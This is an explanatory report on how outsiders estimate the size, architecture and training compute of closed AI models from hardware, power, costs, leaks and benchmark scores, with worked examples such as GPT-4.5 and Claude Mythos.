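# Estimating the Architecture, Parameter Counts and Training Compute of Closed AI Models from Outside

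## What developers withhold and what an outsider can hope to recover

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The companies that build the most capable models sell access to them but mostly don't disclose how many weights the models have, how those weights are arranged, or how much computation the training took. Outsiders try to work these out from chips and electricity use, test scores, prices, speeds, leaks, and the text and numbers that the models return. A closed model is one that outsiders can use but whose weights and construction are unpublished. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its size is known.

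The best-known refusal is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023. It includes long tables of exam results but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised further technical details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report does disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then tuned it with human feedback. It also plots prediction error against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller related models, but on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see that one small model used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how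 much compute either model used.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey from the same month, used that graph to estimate GPT-4's size. It assumed that GPT-4 followed scaling laws from 2020, which are formulas linking a model's error to its size, data and compute, and that errors on code and on ordinary language are comparable. The result was about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens of training text, or about 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Figures that leaked later in 2023 put the parameter count at roughly a tenth of that estimate. If the leaks are right, the error came from the assumptions, and reading the graph more carefully would not have revealed it.

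### What developers publish now

Developers now disclose less about their models than they once did. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that GPT-3 came with a large research paper, GPT-4 with a technical report that left out architecture and compute, and later models with scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards. A system card is a document released with a model that describes its capabilities, risks and safeguards.

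The broadest survey of the industry is an annual index that scores companies on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the 2025 edition replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy, and partly because some companies disclosed less. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, but gave no figure in 2025.

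Developers are less open about the facts that matter here than they are on average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The basic indicator in that category requires size, architecture and simpler facts, such as whether a model accepts images, so a company that publishes only some of them still gets zero on it. Companies that release weights can also score poorly, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. Companies no longer reliably publish even the customary technical reports. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta issued none for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5.

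Recent documents from Anthropic illustrate what an outsider has to work with. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The Claude Opus 5 card, issued the next month, covers biological risk in fine detail, with some test scores given to three decimal places. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a speed up to 30 percent above the previous version's. A fast mode costs twice as much and runs at up to 2.5 times the speed. These prices and speeds are evidence about a model's size, since size affects what the model costs to run and how quickly it can answer.

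Two disclosures from autumn 2026 are of a newer kind. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is roughly how poorly a model predicts, on average, the next token of text it has not seen before. Pachocki conceded that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Their use to outsiders is limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the metric covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and that differences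 in data and in how models split text into tokens make it hard to compare companies. Perplexity also falls both when a developer uses more compute and when it finds a better method, so outsiders cannot tell from the number alone which happened.

### What the numbers refer to

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension, or width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is called the depth. Each layer changes the vector by multiplying it with large tables of learned numbers, which are the model's parameters.

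Width and depth nearly determine the parameter count of a simple model. We can check this with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with downloadable weights. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) gives it 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a hidden dimension, or width, of 1,600. In this design, a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters. Four *d*² of them are for attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and eight *d*² are for a block that processes each vector separately. With *d* = 1,600, that makes 30.7 million parameters per layer and 1.47 billion for 48 layers. The table that turns GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens into vectors adds another 80 million, bringing the total to 1.55 billion, close to the published figure.

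After its last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more table to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithm of a probability is called a logprob (here −0.41 for the most likely token). Some developers' APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a model, return logprobs along with the text.

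GPT-2 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process each token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Each layer of an MoE model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks only a few of them to process each token.

Suppose a model has 20 layers, each with 16 experts of 100 million parameters, and a router picks 2 of the 16 for each token. Attention and the other parts that every token uses add 2 billion parameters. The experts hold 20 × 16 × 100 million = 32 billion parameters, so the model has 34 billion in total. Each token uses only 20 × 2 × 100 million = 4 billion of the expert parameters, plus the shared 2 billion, which makes 6 billion active parameters. The model therefore needs enough memory for 34 billion parameters but does the arithmetic of a 6-billion-parameter model for each token. Increasing the number of experts to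 32 per layer, with the router still picking 2, raises the total to 66 billion but leaves the active count at 6 billion, ignoring a slightly bigger router. Neither count can be worked out from the other without knowing the design, so a headline figure for a closed model's "size" is nearly useless unless it is clear which count is meant.

Memory also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. The invented model fills 68 gigabytes at 16 bits, 34 at 8 bits, and 17 at 4 bits. Developers can train a model at one precision and serve it to customers at a lower one, a practice called quantization. The transparency index has a separate indicator for it.

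Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It grows with the active parameters and the number of training tokens, but the count also depends on conventions. Epoch AI, a research organization whose database of models is the usual source for such figures, counts a multiplication with an addition as two FLOP and does not adjust for numerical precision. It includes pretraining and the compute for any pretrained model that the developer built upon, and records later fine-tuning separately. The transparency index has separate questions for the compute of the final training run and the compute of the whole project, including failed experiments. Those two figures could be far apart, and people who quote a figure for "the compute behind" a model do not always say which one they mean.

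### Targets, evidence and kinds of claim

| Target | Main evidence open to outsiders | What the evidence can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | How much text and fact the model has memorized; leaks | A lower bound or a fitted estimate; a report |
| Active parameters | Price per token and speed of output; leaks | An estimate that leans on assumptions about hardware and profit; a report |
| Width (hidden dimension) | Logits or logprobs from the API | A measurement, if the API returns enough |
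| Depth (layers) | Leaks; the usual proportions of open-weight models | A report, or a loose guess |
| Numerical precision | Chip type, date of training, speed; developers' remarks | Usually an assumption |
| Training compute | Chips, power and time; parameters and data; benchmark scores | A calculation from partly known inputs, or a fitted estimate |

The entries in the right-hand column are not equally reliable. A measurement computes the target from data that the target directly affects. Width is the clearest example. The model's last step expands a vector of that length into a much longer list of logits, and an outsider with enough of these lists can calculate the vector's length. Rounding or an API that returns too little data can spoil the result, but testing the method on an open-weight model will show whether it works.

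Most estimates are inferences from a fitted curve. Epoch AI, for example, fits a curve of benchmark score against training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. The result is the compute that a typical known model would have needed to reach those scores. If a developer has better methods and needs less compute for the same scores, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tries to reduce this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but that helps only to the extent that someone can judge the efficiency of a model no outsider has examined.

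*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a lower bound on a model's parameter count. It asks models for the next word in passages from famous books, on the reasoning that a model's size limits how much text it can memorize. The true count may be several times higher, so averaging the bound with ordinary estimates as though it were a best guess would be a mistake. The bound is also empirical rather than mathematically guaranteed. Nikolić fitted the method to 19 dense models and then tested it on 16 open-weight MoE models. The bound held for all 16, but closed models may differ from them.

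Outsiders can also draw on other people's reports, including leaks, slips and remarks in interviews. These can be exact where every other source is vague, but the person repeating them usually cannot check them. Epoch AI grades its figures by how far off they might be, with a 90 percent chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 31 ("Speculative"). It grades its compute estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative" because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reporting.

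### Who uses the estimates

Researchers who compare models want to control for size. If a closed model beats an open one, the cause may be a better algorithm, better data or more parameters, and Nikolić argues that they cannot tell which without the parameter count. The count does not have to be exact. He considers the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters unimportant and wants to detect gaps of 40 percent or more. He also suggests that developers have a commercial motive for secrecy, because outsiders who knew a model's size could check what it costs to run.

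People who study the pace of AI want training compute figures above all. *AI leaders say they want transparency*, by Bachler and two co-authors at the website Our World in Data (2026), divides the causes of progress into compute and know-how. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a shortage of them could slow progress that rests on compute but not progress that rests on know-how. Separating the two causes requires compute figures, and most of those on the site's chart are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the models have no estimate, that almost every leading model of the past year lacks one, and that none of the leading models has a figure from its developer.

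The same gap makes OpenAI's perplexity figures hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI may have trained much bigger models or learned to train them better, and a compute figure for each of the 13 would help considerably in determining which.

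A third group, journalists and researchers, may want to know whether a model falls under laws that set compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. Developers track their compute for regulators, as Ritchie notes, but this group has to estimate it. With Epoch AI's widest margin, an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP ranges from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, which includes both thresholds.

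## Estimating training compute from chips, time and data

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to calculate training compute, which they need to know to tell whether the AI Act's threshold applies to their models. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Outsiders use the same two formulas with worse inputs. The Commission expects developers to come within 30 percent of the correct figure, while for an outsider, an estimate within a factor of three is good.

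### From chips and time

The first formula is

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

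The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the chip-time, meaning the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. If the number of chips changed during training, work out each period separately and add the results.
2. Identify the chip. For a closed model this may be a guess from the company and the year. Google, for example, would normally use its own TPU chips of the current generation.
3. Identify the numerical precision and look up the chip's peak speed at that precision. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers.
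4. Multiply by the utilization, taking it from similar training runs if the developer hasn't reported it.

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). It did not give the precision, so Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, the likely choice for a major company that year. At 16 bits a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the calculation is

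2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A utilization of 50 percent would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²². A wrong guess about how the chip did its arithmetic can change the estimate more. MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model on one V100 for a week, but did not report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the result by a factor of four.

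### From parameters and data

The second formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer goes through the same data twice, D counts every token twice.

The 6 is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers to find out how to change the parameters so that the model predicts better. For each parameter, it does one multiplication and addition to work out how the parameter should change, and another pair to carry the error back to the previous layer. These four operations bring the total to six.

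The Commission calculates training compute for several unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model took more compute, so a parameter count is of little use for estimating training compute without the amount of data.

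The training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameter count rather than its total. The invented model in the previous section had 34 billion parameters in total and 6 billion active, so training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total would give 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times the correct figure.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is part of attention. That work involves no parameters, and it grows with the length of the text. In the simple design with 12*d*² parameters per layer, it adds a fraction of roughly *n*/12*d*, where *n* is the number of tokens in each training text and *d* is the width. For a width of 12,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens, this is 6 percent. For texts of 128,000 tokens it is 89 percent, although developers usually save such long texts for a short final stage.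 (The Commission's footnote on the subject compares *n*/12 with the number of parameters instead of the width, a test that practically any language model would pass.)

Epoch AI prefers this second formula when it has the inputs, since it avoids guessing the utilization. With closed models it seldom has them.

Combining the two formulas can also give an estimate of a missing number. OpenAI disclosed that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, but not how many tokens it was trained on. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the chips would have done about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 98 trillion tokens. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers, the estimate doubles to 196 trillion, so the token count is uncertain by a factor of two even with exact figures for chip-time and parameters. The estimate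 falls if some of the hours went to later stages of training.

### GPT-4.5 from its chips

The first formula suits GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, better than the second, because OpenAI has published neither the model's parameter count nor its number of training tokens, but there is evidence about the data center. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with both ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The chip estimate is for a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and draws on satellite images and another group's estimate. The duration is based on a judgment that training probably ran from May to September 2024.

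Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate what the run cost, but they work just as well for estimating its compute. The calculation below assumes 16-bit numbers. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |

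The outer columns are too far apart, because the low result would require OpenAI to have had the smallest cluster, the shortest run and the worst utilization all at once. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being that low, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. More often, a low value for one would partly cancel a high value for another.

Combining the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale gives a fairer range, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. From the middle column to the high one, the chip count grows by a factor of 1.58, the duration by 1.35 and the utilization by 1.29. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.46, 0.30 and 0.26. If the three quantities are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of these logarithms. That is 0.61, which corresponds to a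 factor of 1.8. The 80 percent range for GPT-4.5 is then 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its top is about 3.4 times its bottom, compared with 7.6 times in the table.

The inputs may not be independent. A company planning a fixed amount of training would finish sooner on a bigger cluster, and a bigger cluster is harder to use fully. Both effects would narrow the range of the compute estimate.

Other errors could put the true figure outside that range. If OpenAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, the chips could have run up to twice as fast. Goodyear may also have been only one of the sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. The clusters could have been in neighboring buildings, but if any of them was away from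 Goodyear, counting only the chips there gives too low a total.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives a conflicting figure for GPT-4.5 of only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. A figure that low would require utilization of 21 percent even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run. The hardware estimate is more credible, partly because the same list describes GPT-4.5 as similar in scale to xAI's Grok-3, to which it assigns 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times as much.

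### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its estimates by which inputs it had to assume. An estimate is "Confident" (within a factor of 3) if the developer reports every input, or every input except utilization, since a range of 30 to 50 percent changes the result little. An ambiguity like MedBERT's can lower an estimate to "Likely" (within a factor of 10). An estimate is usually "Speculative" (within a factor of 31) because Epoch AI had to use plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time.

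Each model gets one confidence grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model graded "Speculative" may therefore have a fairly good compute estimate but a poor estimate of its parameter count.

Epoch AI's rules would rate the GPT-4.5 estimate above lower than "Confident", because the calculation assumed the numerical precision and the training site. Widened to a 90 percent interval, the range would be a factor of 2.2 either way, which seems narrow enough for "Confident", but it leaves out the uncertainty in those two assumptions.

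### Where the inputs come from

A data center's power capacity is often easier to find out than its number of chips. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to 1,450 watts. A data center with 100 megawatts for its computers can therefore run about 69,000 H100s. If the 100 megawatts also covers cooling and other losses, the number is smaller, because a facility can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computers do.

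OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. If all 1.9 gigawatts had gone to H100s, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips use about 2,090 watts each but have the computing power of two and a half H100s, so using only GB200s would have given OpenAI the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold in each period. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

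Chip estimates based on power can be checked against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI used hourly rental prices to convert that into 1.64 million chips, almost the same as the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differed more, with 506,000 chips from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more here because a fast-growing company's spending over a year doesn't show how many chips it had in December.

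The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an investor memo by OpenAI, a rival that has reasons to shade the estimate. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Capacity added late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimated that the chips at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, equaled 470,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

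These figures cover a company's whole fleet, so they give only an upper limit for any one training run. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers and half for research and development, and Epoch AI thinks most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The GPT-4.5 estimate is consistent with this. At a rental price of about $2.10 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the run would have cost around $390 million, or about 8 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and training in 2024.

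Executives sometimes mention what a model cost, and the same rental prices can be used to convert that cost into compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". If that means $40 million at $2 per H100-hour, Anthropic bought 20 million hours, which at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision gives 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the exact cost, the rental price, the precision and the utilization, none of which Anthropic specified.

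### What to count

Two people with perfect information about a model could still give different figures for its training compute, because every definition includes pretraining but definitions can differ on what else to count. The AI Act refers to the computation used for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and the Commission has had to decide which activities that covers.

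Fine-tuning counts toward training compute, and so does reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than the second formula suggests, because the model first generates its attempts, at two operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes the usual six. An outsider who multiplies 6 by the active parameters and the pretraining tokens leaves out both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This omission used to matter little, since most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed for later training equal to between 1 and 30 percent of the original model's compute.

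Generating synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for training, can take more compute than the training itself. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on those tokens takes only 3 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total includes both, plus the compute for generating any text the developer discarded. If the developer kept one token in ten, generating the data would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations. But if the developer made the data public, none of the compute for generating it would count, because the Commission accepts that developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

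The compute used to train the large model does not count toward the small one, even if the small one learned everything from it. The count also excludes safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research from which only people learned, not the model. By the same reasoning, it would exclude an abandoned training run unless the developer reused its weights. These exclusions suit a law that needs a workable threshold, but an estimate of the compute needed to create a model from scratch would include much of what they leave out.

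To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight. The Commission doesn't count the repeated operations, so the utilization in the first formula should exclude them too. Otherwise, the hardware estimate can be a third too high.

### Whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

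Estimates of GPT-5's compute depend heavily on what is counted. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5. This comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's annual budget for research compute grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

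Reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 made extra compute after pretraining so productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, and that the new methods could match it with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers waiting for a model called GPT-5. In its account, OpenAI therefore pushed the new training as far as it could on a smaller model.

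This is an inference from incentives, and its weak point is that we don't know how much OpenAI scaled up reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million stage would reach $180 million in about eight months, enough to bring the cheaper model level with GPT-4.5. Eleven months passed between September 2024 and GPT-5's release. The conclusion therefore depends on whether shortages of data and experiments slowed OpenAI down. That is plausible, but Epoch AI can't observe the training run directly.

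The article ranks the two models but gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. If the ranking and the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 are both right, GPT-5 took less than about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A more exact estimate depends on which earlier model OpenAI built GPT-5 from. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and the discussion below it, Nesov (2026) suggests that OpenAI reused the pretraining of GPT-4o for the reasoning model o3 and then for GPT-5.1. He implies that this pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. Even if Nesov is right about the reuse, estimates for the GPT-5 series could differ several-fold depending on which GPT-4o figure they use.

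### Estimates for the models of 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Most of the figures in circulation for newer models, including those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, come from forum discussions.

In April 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the safety researcher Greenblatt (2026) guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* that the model had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. He based this on Anthropic's overall compute supply, and later lowered the guess to "maybe 5e26".

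A reply to Greenblatt's post estimates training compute from an assumed power supply of 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set of chips would have a combined peak of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. In three months at 40 percent utilization, it would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The conversion from power to chips agrees well with Epoch AI's figures, but the 300 megawatts is a weak assumption. It would have been about a fifth of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, which is reasonable, though no disclosure supports that share over another. If Anthropic had used the whole Indiana campus for three months, the same method would give 2.9 × 10²⁷. Using 16-bit numbers would lower the estimate for the 300-megawatt run to about 6 × 10²⁶, close to Greenblatt's revised guess.

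Nesov also arrives at 1.3 × 10²⁷, for a model that he identifies as probably Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. That adds little support, because the reply to Greenblatt appears to be his too (others in the thread address its writer as Vladimir, Nesov's first name). He also gives the model 1.3 trillion active parameters, but this isn't evidence for the compute figure, because it follows from that figure if the developer used about 120 training tokens per active parameter. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos's abilities, notes that Epoch AI's long-term trend would put a leading model at roughly 10²⁷ by now. Its author looked for reliable estimates of recent models and found none, and a trend in other companies' models is weak evidence about this one.

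| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | A remark about cost; Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with smaller and rival models; Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's chips and days, 16-bit numbers, 30 to 50% utilization |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements; Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos | 5 × 10²⁶, lowered from 10²⁷ | Anthropic's overall compute supply; Greenblatt |
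| Claude Mythos 5 (probably) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Assumed power, three months, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization; Nesov |

The forum figures are higher than Epoch AI analyst Josh You expected for 2026. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, he said that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and that he did not expect one until 2027. His forecast may have been a year too cautious, or the Mythos estimates may be too high. Numerical precision could also account for part of the gap. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI and the Commission count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can nearly double its training compute with the same chips and training time.

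## Estimating compute and size from benchmark scores

Developers that don't disclose their chips or training data still publish benchmark scores, and anyone with access to a model can run more tests. Scores generally rise with training compute, so an outsider can estimate a closed model's size or compute by finding models of known size or compute that score about as well. This may be the only way to estimate training compute when nobody has identified the hardware used.

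### Matching the GPT-3 models

By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to four versions of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci, without disclosing their sizes. Its GPT-3 paper had described eight models, with 124 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported their scores on standard tests. Leo Gao, writing on the blog of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, ran the four versions on some of the same tests and looked for the model in the paper whose scores were closest to each version's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of these tests. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description.

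| API model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Closest published model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 51.6 | 43.4 | 350 million | 54.3 | 43.6 |
| babbage | 62.4 | 54.5 | 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 54.7 |
| curie | 68.5 | 68.5 | 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| davinci | 74.8 | 78.1 | 175 billion | 76.2 | 78.9 |

Gao thought this evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, because his versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably still tuning the API models. He was right about at least ada and babbage, whose widths other researchers later measured through the API.

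The matching worked because the candidates all came from one published family. OpenAI had trained the eight models in much the same way on the same data, so size accounted for nearly all the difference between their scores. Gao also had only eight sizes to choose from, and without that list his estimate for curie would have been much less precise. If we interpolate between neighboring models, curie's LAMBADA score corresponds to 4.0 billion parameters, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, corresponds to 8.3 billion. Only one of the eight models falls between those sizes.

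Comparisons across families are less reliable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that each family has its own relationship between compute and scores. Parameter counts predict scores even less well than compute does. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 51 percent, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, scored 49 percent. Training after pretraining can also change a score greatly without changing the model's size. Ministral 3 14B scored 2.5 percent with pretraining alone and 35 percent after its developer trained it to follow instructions.

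### Reading compute off a curve

Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from scores, which it calls imputation, draws on many families at once. It has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the closed model.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the known models' scores and the logarithm of their compute.
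3. Find the point on each curve where the score equals the closed model's, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of these readings.

The curve is S-shaped because weak models get almost everything wrong and strong ones almost everything right, so extra compute changes the score most in between. Suppose the curve for one benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 25)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would then score 18, 50 and 82 percent. To go from a score *s* back to compute, we rearrange the formula:

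x = 25 + ln(s / (1 − s)) / 1.5

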